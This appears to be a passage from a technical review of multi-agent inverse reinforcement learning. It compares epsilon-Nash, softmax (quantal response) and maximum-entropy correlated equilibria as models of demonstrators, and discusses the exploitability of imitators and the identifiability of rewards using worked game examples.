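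In the defection game, an agent who cooperates with probability p would gain exactly p by always defecting. With ε = 0.582, the value from the proof at τ = 1, the agents are therefore in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium whenever neither cooperates more than 58.2% of the time. Of these pairs of policies, only the one in which both agents cooperate 26.9% of the time maximises return plus entropy at that temperature. Reducing epsilon to the exact gain of 0.269 still allows every pair with lower rates of cooperation, including the exact Nash equilibrium, in which both agents always defect. The correct claim would have been that the softmax policies imply an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, since an observer who knows only that the demonstrators are in such an equilibrium can't conclude that they follow a softmax policy.

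## What does an epsilon-Nash guarantee leave open?

An epsilon-Nash guarantee limits how much each agent could gain by deviating. It doesn't determine how often the agents take any particular action, or how bad their worst actions are. Liu and colleagues proved the guarantee for the recovered reward, so it doesn't show that any agent plays well under the true one.

### Many policies, no prediction

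Suppose a driver can take the main road, worth 1 on average given what the other drivers do, or a side road, worth 0.9, or run a red light, worth −9. By always taking the main road instead, the driver would gain

0.1 × P(side road) + 10 × P(red light)

With ε = 0.1, the epsilon-Nash condition allows drivers who have no action in common. One driver could always take the side road, while another could take the main road 99% of the time and run the red light the remaining 1%.

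No softmax driver behaves like either of them. A softmax policy always gives better actions higher probability, so a softmax driver takes the main road more often than the side road at every temperature. To run the red light 1% of the time, a softmax driver would need a temperature of about 2.55, where a loss of 0.1 matters so little that the driver would also take the side road about 49% of the time. The softmax policies that meet the condition for ε = 0.1 form a single curve, with τ running from 0 to about 2.2, while the epsilon-Nash policies fill a region around it.

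This is a problem for an observer who wants to infer a reward. Take the player in the defection game who cooperates 12 times in 100, and let g again be the payoff from defecting minus the payoff from cooperating. If g is positive, the player could gain 0.12g by always defecting. If g is negative, the player could gain 0.88|g| by always cooperating. The player therefore meets the epsilon-Nash condition whenever

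−1.14ε ≤ g ≤ 8.33ε

The observer can't even tell whether the player prefers defecting. The observer also can't pick the most likely value in this range, because the condition only classifies policies as allowed or not allowed and doesn't give a probability for the record. The softmax model gives a single answer, g = 1.99τ, but only because it assumes a particular form of mistake.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium is "not necessarily unique". CoDAIL still produces a definite policy because it maximises an objective that includes entropy. The epsilon-Nash condition describes the result but is not used in training.

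### Limiting every action

For exact Nash equilibrium, the condition on average returns is equivalent to the support condition on individual actions. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) relaxes both conditions by ε, which makes them no longer equivalent. Liu and colleagues relax the condition on the average. Relaxing the support condition instead gives a well-supported epsilon-Nash equilibrium, in which agents give positive probability only to actions whose returns are within ε of the best. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) uses this stricter version to show that equilibria are hard to compute.

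The averaged version lets a player use an action that is arbitrarily far from a best response, as long as it is rare enough, which *Polylogarithmic Supports are required for Approximate Well-Supported Nash Equilibria below 2/3* (2013) calls a "practical drawback". If running the red light were worth −999, a driver who did it once in 10,000 trips would still be within ε = 0.1. With the same ε, the well-supported version would never allow running the red light, though it would let the driver take the side road on every trip.

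But the original objection to Nash equilibrium also applies to the well-supported version. A softmax policy gives every action positive probability, so ε must be at least the gap between the agent's best and worst actions. In the defection game this gap is 1 at every positive temperature. Even at τ = 0.1, where each agent could gain only 0.000045 on average by deviating, the well-supported version needs ε = 1. That allows every policy in the game, since no action loses more than 1. Any smaller ε allows only the exact Nash equilibrium, under which a single cooperative choice again makes the likelihood of the record zero.

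*Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) notes that, with n players and payoffs between 0 and 1, an averaged equilibrium can be converted into a well-supported one if ε rises to roughly n√ε. An agent who could gain at most ε can't give more than √ε of its probability to actions that lose more than √ε, so deleting those actions changes the other players' payoffs only slightly. The conversion doesn't help an observer, because it deletes the mistakes that need explaining. In the defection game, it would turn the player who cooperates 12% of the time into one who always defects.

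The same arithmetic is the best defence of Liu and colleagues' choice of epsilon-Nash. If an agent could gain at most ε by changing its strategy, it takes actions that are worse than its best one by k or more with probability at most ε/k. With ε = 0.1, no driver runs the red light more than 1% of the time. This holds whether the mistakes come from a softmax, from slips that ignore the stakes, or from poor reasoning about other people. The softmax model makes sharper predictions, but they can be wrong. In the centipede game, people made more late mistakes than it allowed. Someone who only wants to know whether drivers have much reason to change their behaviour doesn't need a model of mistakes. The relaxation from Nash to epsilon-Nash is correct as a statement about incentives, but it doesn't supply the likelihood that Yu and colleagues wanted from an equilibrium concept.

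### The free scale of the reward

Even as a statement about incentives, a small epsilon means little unless something fixes the scale of the reward, because behaviour determines only the ratio of the payoff gap to the temperature. Suppose two observers see the same 100 choices by the player who cooperates 12% of the time. The observer who assumes τ = 1 infers a gap of 1.99 and an average loss of 0.239. The observer who assumes τ = 0.05 infers a gap of 0.10 and an average loss of 0.012, which looks much closer to optimal.

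In both cases the loss is 12% of the gap. With two actions, the loss divided by the gap always equals the frequency of the worse action. So once the observer divides out the scale, epsilon adds no information to the record.

Liu and colleagues argue that epsilon is small partly because they use a small temperature, τ. But for a fixed record of demonstrations, lowering τ shrinks the inferred payoffs and epsilon in the same proportion, even though the demonstrators play no better.

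*Blind Inverse Game Theory* describes the same ambiguity in zero-sum games, where a nearly rational agent playing for low stakes behaves exactly like a very irrational one playing for high stakes. The paper removes the ambiguity by assuming the observer knows the norm (overall size) of the reward parameters. If the assumed norm is wrong, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the parameters are unaffected. One test uses a game with 20 actions per player, a true norm of 5 and a true temperature of 2. The assumed norm varies from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. By the paper's formula, the estimated temperature then ranges from 0.2 to 20, so the general bound on the gain, τ log(number of actions), would range from 0.6 to 60 for identical behaviour.

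Daskalakis's *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium* instead measures the gain as a fraction of the payoff. Multiplying every payoff by a constant doesn't change this fraction, but adding a constant does. Suppose defecting pays 3 and cooperating pays 2. A player who cooperates 12% of the time gives up 4% of the best payoff. If every payoff were 100 higher, the same player would give up about 0.1%. Maximum-entropy IRL also leaves this added constant undetermined.

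An observer can get the scale from outside the record, for example by knowing that an experimenter paid the players in cents. A penalty on the reward function can also fix a scale, but that scale may have little to do with the true stakes, as happens with CoDAIL's penalty.

### Whose gain, under which reward?

Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

- what the demonstrators could gain by deviating under the recovered reward
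- what the demonstrators could gain under the true reward
- what an agent could gain under the true reward by deviating from the learned policies.

Liu and colleagues' proof bounds only the demonstrators' gain under the recovered reward. If the demonstrators in the defection game are softmax players with a true temperature of 1, they cooperate 26.9% of the time. If an observer then trains imitators with CoDAIL's objective at τ = 0.05, the imitators cooperate about 28.7% of the time, as calculated in the previous section.

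CoDAIL's recovered reward for an action is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that the action came from a demonstrator. The imitators behave almost like the demonstrators, cooperating with probability 0.287 compared with 0.269, so D is close to one half for both actions. For cooperation, 1 − D is 0.287/(0.287 + 0.269), or 0.516, and for defection it is 0.494. The recovered reward is therefore only about 0.045 higher for defecting than for cooperating, while the true difference is 1.

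| Policies | Reward | Most an agent could gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrators | Recovered | 0.012 |
| Demonstrators | True | 0.269 |
| Imitators | True | 0.287 |

At τ = 0.05, the proof's clean bound, τ times the demonstrators' entropy, is 0.029. The demonstrators' true possible gain is about nine times as large. The proof is still correct because it covers only one number in the table, 0.012.

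The difference is even larger if the demonstrators are bad at the game. Suppose they always cooperate because someone told them to. IRL would infer that they prefer cooperating, and under that reward they would have almost nothing to gain by deviating. Under the true payoffs, each would gain 1. Liu and colleagues write that they don't need demonstrators who do well, because their method treats any demonstrators as being in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium under some unknown reward. Such a reward always exists, because nobody can gain by deviating if every reward is zero. The assumption therefore holds however the demonstrators play, so it can't be used to tell whether they played well.

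The proof's inequality applies to the true reward if the demonstrators maximise true return plus entropy. The temperature in the bound is then the demonstrators' own, measured in units of the true reward, rather than one the observer picks for training. In the example, that temperature is 1, which gives a bound of 0.582.

### Exploiting the imitators

The exploitability of learned policies is how much an agent could gain by deviating from them. It matters when the imitators face agents who are free to deviate. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) consider an app that learns to recommend routes by imitating an earlier version. If every driver follows the recommendations, the new routes only need to be as good as the old ones on average, and the shortfall is called the value gap. If drivers can ignore the app, the relevant measure is regret, the most that a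 driver could gain by ignoring it. The regret gap is the new app's regret minus the old one's.

For any particular deviation, Tang and colleagues split an agent's gain against the learned policies into three parts:

- how much more the deviation earns against the learned policies than against the demonstrators
- what the agent would gain from the deviation against the demonstrators
- the agent's value gap.

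In the entry game, A earns 2 by entering against the imitator who shares where B would have fought, and 0 by entering against the demonstrator, a difference of 2. Entering against the demonstrator would have left A worse off by 1. The value gap is zero, so the total is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. The record contains no information about the difference of 2.

By definition, the learned policies' regret is the demonstrators' regret plus the regret gap. A guarantee for the learned policies therefore needs a bound on how much the demonstrators could gain by deviating under the true reward, which the 2020 proof doesn't give. It also needs evidence about what the demonstrators would have done in states they didn't visit.

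Softmax demonstrators seem to avoid the second difficulty, because they reach every state that some sequence of actions can reach. Bergerault and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators are in a Nash equilibrium that visits every state, then imitators who match how often each state and joint action occur together are also in a Nash equilibrium. Matching only how often each state occurs isn't enough. In one of their examples, two agents share a reward. The demonstrators and imitators both visit all three states equally often, but the demonstrators always choose matching actions and earn an average of 2/3 per step, while the imitators always mismatch and earn −1.

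Even if the demonstrators have some chance of visiting every state, that may not help much when the record is limited. Tang and colleagues' guarantee for ordinary imitation weakens in proportion to 1/β, where β is the demonstrators' probability of visiting the state they visit least often, and 1/β can grow exponentially with the length of the game. At temperature τ = 0.1, a softmax agent with two options picks one whose value is 1 lower about once in 22,000 choices. A state that requires three such mistakes in a row would appear about once in ten trillion attempts. Lowering the temperature reduces the total value the demonstrators lose through mistakes, but it also makes these states rarer in the data.

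Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, work out how much data imitators need when the demonstrators play an exact Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. Their bound on the imitators' exploitability falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded games. But the bound contains a factor for how much more often a player exploiting the imitators would visit some state than the demonstrators did. If that player can reach a state missing from the record, the factor is infinite. In some games the exploitability then stays constant however much data the imitators have, even if they know the rules.

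A record can be inadequate even when it covers every state that a best response to the demonstrators would reach. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a three-state game. One player decides whether to go to a state where the two play a version of matching pennies. A competent opponent would win there, so at equilibrium the player stays away, and the record never shows how the opponent would have played. The player can gain by going there against an imitator who plays badly in that state. For any method that learns from a fixed record, there is a game of this kind in which the expected exploitability is at least (H − 1)/60, where H is the number of steps.

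Both papers remedy this by asking the demonstrators what they would do in states that the learner chooses. The newer method needs a number of answers proportional to 1/ε², so halving the target exploitability takes four times as many answers. With the older method that didn't require a separate program for computing best responses, halving it took 256 times as many. Recorded demonstrators, such as the drivers in a traffic dataset, usually can't answer questions.

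When only the record is available, even measuring the problem is difficult. Bergerault and colleagues show that finding the smallest exploitability compatible with a given imitation error is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, even in a one-shot game with two players and known payoffs. They do give an upper bound for games in which each demonstrator's policy is best whatever the others do, as defecting is in the defection game. With n agents and rewards between −1 and 1, the exploitability is at most

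2n e / (1 − γ)²

where e is the imitation error, the sum of the absolute differences in an agent's action probabilities, averaged over the states the demonstrators visit. For two agents and γ = 0.99, this is 40,000e. Exploitability can't exceed 200 in such a game anyway, so the bound is informative only if e is below 0.005.

For other games, the bound has an extra term for how far an agent's best response can move when the others' policies are slightly wrong. Bergerault and colleagues measured this in a game of tag on a six-square grid. They computed the equilibrium with entropy included, added noise to create 250 imitators, and repeated this at several temperatures. Higher temperatures tended to make the best responses move less. They caution that this doesn't necessarily make the imitators less exploitable, because their bound is loose. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the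 small temperature that keeps Liu and colleagues' epsilon low is also best for imitators that will face strategic opponents.

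## Can entropy be combined with equilibrium without assuming that agents make mistakes?

Entropy can be combined with equilibrium without assuming mistakes if it is used in the observer's prediction and the agents care only about return. The observer doesn't know exactly how the agents play, and so predicts the most random behaviour that an equilibrium condition allows. Researchers have done this with exact equilibria since at least 2007, and since 2011 with a limit on how much agents could gain by deviating.

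### The most random correlated equilibrium

Most of this work uses correlated equilibrium. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, in *Inverse Correlated Equilibrium for Matrix Games*, give the example of two drivers who meet at a crossing:

| | B goes | B stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goes | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| A stops | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If a shared signal recommends each joint action a with probability P(a), the condition for a correlated equilibrium is that, for every agent i and every pair of actions x and y,

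Σ P(x, a₋ᵢ) [rᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0, summed over the others' actions a₋ᵢ

The left side is what agent i would gain on average by playing y whenever the signal recommends x. A traffic light that lets each driver go half the time meets the condition. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent.

These conditions are linear in P, so any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. Since entropy is strictly concave, exactly one correlated equilibrium has the highest entropy, and Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade (2007) propose selecting it in *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria*. Under it, each driver at the crossing goes alone 33.4% of the time, both stop 29.9% of the time, and they crash 3.3% of the time. A driver told to go faces a 1 in 11 chance of a crash, which makes going and stopping equally good.

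Ortiz and colleagues show that the solution has an exponential form:

P(a) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ Σ_y λᵢ(aᵢ, y) [rᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)])

Each λ is a nonnegative multiplier on one of the equilibrium conditions, and it is zero if the agent strictly prefers the recommended action. At the crossing, the multiplier on switching from "go" to "stop" is about 0.11 for each driver, and each driver's other multiplier is zero. With ten agents and four actions each, the formula needs 120 multipliers, while a full list of probabilities would have more than a million entries.

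This looks like a softmax, but no agent makes mistakes or is rewarded for randomness. The multipliers are set so that obeying the signal is a best response.

It is harder to say why agents would choose this equilibrium. At the crossing it gives each driver an average payoff of zero, while the traffic light gives 0.5. Ortiz and colleagues suggest that players might choose it to hide their behaviour, since none of them could become less predictable by moving to another correlated equilibrium while the others' joint behaviour stayed the same. They also give algorithms that reach the equilibrium through a form of negotiation before play. But in their preliminary experiments with a standard family of learning rules, play didn't seem to settle on any particular correlated equilibrium. The equilibrium is therefore easier to defend as a cautious prediction than as a description of what agents do.

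*Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2011) extends the idea to games with several steps. The equilibrium conditions must hold in every state, including states that play never reaches, and causal entropy replaces ordinary entropy. In these games an agent's gain from switching depends on later play, so the conditions multiply unknown probabilities together and the problem is hard to solve all at once. The paper therefore solves the game backwards. With the later payoffs and entropies already known, each state is a one-shot problem with linear conditions.

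Working backwards gives a single prediction, but not always the maximum-entropy distribution that their definition describes. Suppose A chooses between a safe payoff of 0.6 and playing the coordination game with B. In the most random equilibrium of the coordination game, both players toss coins, which is worth 0.5, so the backward calculation has A always take the safe payoff. If the two players instead matched 60% of the time, which is also a correlated equilibrium, A would be indifferent and could randomise at both steps, giving more entropy overall.

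Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 100 random games with three agents and 100 with four. They computed seven correlated equilibria for each game, such as the one with the highest total payoff and the one that is worst for a particular agent, and used each to predict the others. With four agents, the maximum-entropy equilibrium had an average log-loss of 3.48 bits. The other six averaged between 4.2 and 5.9 bits, worse than the 4 bits for guessing uniformly among the 16 joint actions. These averages exclude cases where a prediction gave zero probability to an outcome that occurred, which made up 17.6% of cases for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The test shows that the method is robust when the observer doesn't know which equilibrium the agents are playing, but all the simulated agents were in equilibrium, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts agents who make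 mistakes.

### What MA-GAIL does with Nash equilibrium

Song and colleagues apply the same principle to Nash equilibrium. Their algorithm, MA-GAIL, trains independent policies to imitate several demonstrators, and they define the solution of a game as the Nash equilibrium with the highest causal entropy. (Song and Ermon, two of its authors, made the incompatibility claim with Yu a year later.)

The printed formula doesn't match that definition. It minimises the agents' total shortfall from best responses minus their entropy, so it allows a larger shortfall in exchange for more entropy. In the defection game, an agent who cooperates with probability p has a shortfall of p. Minimising p − H(p) gives p = 26.9%, which is the softmax equilibrium at τ = 1, not the Nash equilibrium. The formula approaches the definition only when rewards are very large compared with entropy.

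Their inverse problem moves further from Nash equilibrium. They begin with the conditions for a Nash equilibrium π*, written so that no sequence of an agent's own actions does better than its equilibrium policy. They attach a multiplier to each condition and set it to the probability that some alternative policy πᵢ would produce that sequence while the others play π*. As the sequences get longer, the weighted sum of the conditions becomes

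Σᵢ [Vᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π*)]

This is the sum of what each agent would gain by deviating alone. The observer replaces π* with the demonstrators' policies and looks for rewards that make this sum as small as possible.

This is an ordinary test for Nash equilibrium until Song and colleagues add τHᵢ(πᵢ) to the deviating agent's return, which makes the deviation an entropy-regularised best response to fixed demonstrators. Liu and colleagues use the same objective in CoDAIL. The objective models demonstrators as softmax players, regardless of how the paper defines a solution.

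For the player who cooperates 12% of the time, the inverse problem at τ = 1 gives a payoff gap of 1.99 in favour of defecting. In the highest-entropy Nash equilibrium under that reward, the player always defects, so solving the game doesn't return the demonstrated behaviour. A theorem in the paper links the inverse problem to solving the game, but its proof assumes that each agent maximises the entropy-regularised objective, so it supports the softmax version and not the Nash version. The theorem also assumes that the game has a unique solution, because a mixture of two Nash equilibria usually isn't a Nash equilibrium.

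The observer has recordings of the demonstrators but not their policies, so in the practical algorithm each agent trains against the other agents' learned policies. An agent's causal entropy depends on which states it visits, and therefore on whom it plays against, so the entropy term would change when the opponents did. Song and colleagues avoid this by setting τ to zero, which removes the term. The remaining objective measures the difference between the learned and demonstrated behaviour, and the demonstrators' own policies minimise it, however sub-optimal they are.

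MA-GAIL can therefore imitate a player who cooperates 12% of the time, but only because its training objective no longer contains either Nash equilibrium or entropy. It also can't recover the reward because, as Yu and colleagues point out, the discriminator in this kind of training ends up giving every action a probability of one half.

### From exact equilibrium to a cap on regret

Choosing the most random equilibrium doesn't help an observer who sees a dominated action, because every correlated equilibrium still gives that action zero probability.

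This changes if the equilibrium condition is relaxed slightly. Ortiz and colleagues also consider approximate equilibria, in which an agent may gain up to ε by switching. They do so for the technical reason that an exponential formula with finite multipliers can't produce a probability of exactly zero. In such an equilibrium of the defection game, each agent cooperates with probability at most ε. For ε below one half, entropy is highest when both agents randomise independently and each cooperates with probability ε. At ε ≈ 0.269, this is the softmax equilibrium for τ = 1.

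For one agent facing fixed opponents, the match holds with any number of actions if the observer caps the agent's average loss. Maximising entropy subject to

Σ p(a) [M − Q(a)] ≤ ε

where M is the highest Q(a), gives p(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/τ), with 1/τ as the multiplier on the cap. So an observer can start with the kind of condition in Liu and colleagues' reply, maximise entropy, and arrive at a softmax. The observer needs to believe only that the agent loses no more than ε on average. The entropy picks out one prediction from the many that an epsilon-Nash condition allows.

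This calculation needs both ε and the payoffs, and an observer doing IRL knows neither. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) presents a method that works without them.

They assume a one-shot game in which each agent's payoff is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel. The weights w are unknown and the same for everyone. A deviation f replaces one of an agent's actions with another, and the regret R(σ, w) of a joint distribution σ is the largest average gain that any agent could get from any deviation. If σ is the demonstrated behaviour and σ̂ is the prediction, strong rationality requires

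R(σ̂, w) ≤ R(σ, w) for every w

The demonstrators' own regret replaces ε. The condition must cover every w because the observer doesn't know the true one. If it failed for some w, agents with that reward would have more reason to deviate from the predicted behaviour than from their actual behaviour. Multiplying w by a constant scales both sides equally, so it doesn't matter here that the reward's scale is undetermined.

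Checking infinitely many rewards sounds impossible, but Waugh and colleagues reduce the condition to a finite set of linear ones. Let v_f(σ) be the average change in the features that deviation f would cause under σ. The gain from f is then the product w · v_f(σ). Strong rationality holds exactly when, for every f,

v_f(σ̂) = Σ_g η_g v_g(σ)

where the weights η_g are at least zero, add up to 1, and can differ for each f. In other words, each predicted change must be an average of the demonstrated changes. If one fell outside the set of such averages, a plane would separate it from them, and the direction perpendicular to the plane would be a reward under which the prediction had more regret. The distributions that meet these conditions form the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope, a polytope being a region with flat sides.

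In the defection game, the conditions determine exactly how often each player cooperates. Suppose the only feature is the money a player receives, and both demonstrators cooperate 12% of the time. If players like money (w = 1), a demonstrator could gain 0.12 by replacing cooperation with defection. If they dislike it (w = −1), a demonstrator could gain 0.88 by replacing defection with cooperation. The prediction must respect both limits, so each player cooperates at most 12% of the time and defects at most 88% of the time, which means each must cooperate exactly 12% of the time.

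In larger games the polytope usually contains infinitely many distributions, and Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. Among strongly rational predictions, this has the smallest worst-case log-loss. It has the form

σ̂(a) = exp(−Σ_f λ_f · r_f(a)) / Z

where r_f(a) is the change in features that f would cause at joint action a, so outcomes with high regret are unlikely. Each λ_f acts as a reward vector for one deviation, and a weighted average of them gives an estimate of w. In the defection game, the two multipliers for each player add up to ln(88/12) = 1.99, the same number as the softmax model's ratio of payoff gap to temperature.

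The prediction keeps only the information that affects regret. Suppose the two demonstrators always choose the same action, and cooperate 12% of the time. The gain from defecting doesn't depend on what the other player does, so the method predicts that they choose independently and both cooperate only 1.4% of the time. The players also share one cap, so if one demonstrator cooperates 12% of the time and the other 30%, the method predicts 30% for both, unless the observer gives each player a separate set of features.

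### How much data it needs

Waugh and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the recorded regret exceeds the true regret by at most ε Δ ‖w‖₁ for every w if the number of observations is at least

(2/ε²) log(2 |Φ| K / δ)

Here ε is the chosen accuracy, Δ is the largest change in any feature, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, |Φ| is the number of deviations and K is the number of features. The number of joint actions doesn't appear in the formula. With seven agents, four actions each and four features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 require about 1,900 observations. An eighth agent would quadruple the number of joint actions but add only about 27 observations.

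In their experiment, seven simulated drivers each choose one of four routes home, which makes 16,384 possible outcomes. The drivers care mostly about travel time and slightly about fuel, and their behaviour is an approximate correlated equilibrium chosen for its high total payoff. With few observations, the method predicted this behaviour better than three alternatives: counting outcomes, a logistic model based on each outcome's payoffs, and single-agent maximum-entropy IRL fitted to each driver separately. The method came close to its best accuracy with 16 observations, and counting outcomes became more accurate only after about 10,000.

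The theorem doesn't explain this success. With 16 observations and δ = 0.05, it guarantees an ε of about 1.09, which is close to the largest possible error in the regret.

Waugh and colleagues then changed the game and predicted the new behaviour without new observations. The table gives the log-loss, where lower is better.

| Change to the game | Logistic model | Waugh and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- |
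| New highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| Eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

They report a log-loss of about 2.7 for the true behaviour, so with the new highway the method closed most of the gap between the logistic model's log-loss and that figure. They also report about 6.8 for uniform guessing, which is puzzling because guessing among 16,384 outcomes should give 9.7 in natural logarithms or 14 in bits. The comparison between the two methods is therefore more reliable than the comparison with guessing.

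Transfer also needs an assumption about how regret changes between games. Waugh and colleagues assume that, for every w, regret in the new game is at most κ times regret in the old one. They leave κ out of the calculation and allow violations with a penalty.

The method can go badly wrong when the stakes change. Suppose the original players cooperate 12% of the time, and a new version of the defection game doubles the advantage of defecting. With κ = 1, each player may cooperate at most 6% of the time and defect at most 44% of the time, which is impossible because the two must add up to 100%. Relaxing the limits just enough to make them consistent gives 31% cooperation, so the method predicts more cooperation when the advantage of defecting grows. With κ = 2 it predicts 12%, and a softmax with a fixed temperature predicts about 2%.

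### What this means for the 2019 claim

In 2011, Waugh and colleagues published a maximum-entropy method that uses the regret measure behind correlated equilibrium and is explicitly meant for imperfect agents. For the player in the defection game, it predicts exactly the 12% cooperation rate that an exact equilibrium rules out. In 2019, Yu and colleagues questioned whether methods based on Nash or correlated equilibrium could handle irrational demonstrators. Their claim is right about methods that require exact equilibrium, but it is too broad if it covers methods that only limit regret.

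Yu and colleagues cite a 2013 version of this work among earlier methods that rely on tables and on linear or quadratic programming. They object, fairly, that such methods don't scale to large games with unknown dynamics. Each training step of the 2011 method sums over all joint actions, and with 20 drivers there would be more than a trillion. Waugh and colleagues mention shortcuts for games with suitable structure, such as those in which each player's payoff depends on only a few others. The 2011 method also requires the observer to list the relevant features in advance, whereas MA-AIRL learns a reward function with a neural network.

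The output is a joint distribution, which is enough to forecast traffic but not to control several robots that have no shared signal, because they need separate policies. The 2011 experiment didn't test the method on poor play, since the simulated drivers were close to equilibrium. The method's constraints allow for mistakes, but these results don't show how well it predicts people who make serious ones.

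Ziebart and colleagues had left unknown rewards and approximate rationality in Markov games for future work. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) applies causal entropy to inferring rewards in decision processes and to computing equilibria in sequential games, but presents these as separate applications.

*Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, from January 2026, returns to exact correlated equilibrium in very small games. The correlated equilibria of a two-player coordination game form a polytope with five corners, each with a known formula. Any correlated equilibrium is a weighted average of the corners, so the observer can fit the corner weights and the payoffs together by maximum likelihood.

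The method works well when the data come from a correlated equilibrium. In a simulated traffic game with 2,000 observations, its average error in the reward weights was 0.017, compared with 0.043 for the paper's model of simultaneous softmax responses and 0.111 for a 2013 method by Bestick and colleagues. When the drivers received instructions from a signal, the method predicted 86.4% of actions correctly, compared with 41.8% for the 2013 method. In a simpler game with fixed payoffs, its average error was 0.084 on weights between 0.3 and 0.7. The data from that game contain only three independent frequencies, too few to determine all the payoffs and corner weights.

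When the drivers had no signal, both methods based on correlated equilibrium fitted poorly. The softmax-response model predicted 72.6% of actions correctly, but the paper gives no accuracy for the other two methods in this test, so the size of the model's advantage is unknown. The five-corner formula also assumes that no action is dominated, which excludes the defection game.

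## How does the choice of equilibrium change the reward that is recovered?

An agent in an exact Nash equilibrium shows an observer which actions are at least as good as the alternatives. An agent who responds by softmax also shows how much better those actions are, in units of the temperature. The equilibrium the observer assumes therefore determines which rewards fit the behaviour. A reward is identifiable if no other reward fits, apart from harmless variations such as adding a constant.

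### Rewards that fit an exact equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi define the feasible reward set as every reward function under which the observed policies form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose both agents in the defection game always defect. The only constraint on A's payoffs is then that defecting against a defector gives A at least as much as cooperating. A's payoffs against a cooperator can be anything, because B never cooperates. So the observer can't rule out a game in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 5 and is a second equilibrium.

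Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate the problem with the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. If the observer sees only the stag equilibrium, both of these games fit:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hunt stag | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| A hunts stag, B hunts hare | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| A hunts hare, B hunts stag | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
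| Both hunt hare | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In Game 1, hunting stag is better whatever the other hunter does. Game 2 has new equilibria in which one hunter hunts stag and the other hunts hare. Both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium in either game.

These errors matter when someone uses the recovered reward to choose new policies. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that, for any method that picks a non-constant reward from the feasible set, there is a game in which agents who play some equilibrium of the recovered reward could gain an amount of order 1/(1 − γ) by deviating under the true reward. This is the largest possible gain in a discounted game, up to a constant factor.

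Their proposed remedy is to require that every equilibrium of the true game is also an equilibrium under the recovered reward. This helps in the stag hunt, which has a third equilibrium where each hunter goes for the stag with some probability q and is indifferent between the two options:

q × (advantage of stag against a stag hunter) = (1 − q) × (advantage of hare against a hare hunter)

Knowing q gives the ratio of the two advantages. But a reward of zero everywhere still passes the test, and an observer rarely sees every equilibrium of a game.

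### What softmax players reveal

Freihaut and Ramponi then assume that the demonstrators are in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Taking the logarithm of A's softmax policy gives, for every state s and action a,

Σ π_B(b | s) r(s, a, b) = τ log π_A(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)], summed over B's actions b

The left side is A's reward for action a, averaged over B's actions. V is A's value, including entropy, and s′ is the next state. The observer doesn't know V, and each choice of V gives a different feasible reward. In a one-shot game, V is a single constant, so the observer learns each action's average payoff up to that constant.

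In their experiments on simple games, rewards recovered from a QRE correlated better with the true rewards than those recovered from a single Nash equilibrium. The QRE rewards also created no new equilibria in deterministic policies. But some rewards that fit a QRE do create them, as the defection game shows. At τ = 1 both agents cooperate 26.9% of the time, so the observer infers that defecting is worth 1 more on average. The average would also be 1 if defecting lost 1 against a cooperator and gained 1.74 against a defector, but mutual cooperation would then be a Nash equilibrium.

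Behaviour gives only one average payoff for each of A's actions, while A has a separate payoff for each joint action. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that only average rewards are identifiable without further assumptions. Assuming linear separability helps. It means that A's reward is the sum of one term for A's own action and another for B's. The defection game has this structure, because defecting adds 1 to an agent's payoff and the other's cooperation adds 2. An observer who knows the game is separable can infer that defecting is worth exactly 1 more than cooperating against any opponent. The observer can't infer the 2, because it never affects A's choice, and so can't tell from play alone that both agents would be better off cooperating.

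Watching A face different opponents also helps. In a one-shot game, two opponents who cooperate at different rates give two averages, which are enough to work out A's advantage from defecting against a cooperator and against a defector separately. For longer games, Freihaut and Ramponi prove that two opponents can be enough to recover A's average reward up to a constant, provided they lead to sufficiently different state transitions while giving A the same average rewards. The requirement of equal average rewards is restrictive. In the defection game, A's average payoff from cooperating is twice B's cooperation rate, so it changes whenever that rate does.

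Softmax demonstrators can also require far more data. To recover the feasible set to accuracy ε, Freihaut and Ramponi show that it is enough, apart from logarithmic factors, to take a number of samples proportional to

γ² R² |S| |A| |B| / [(1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴]

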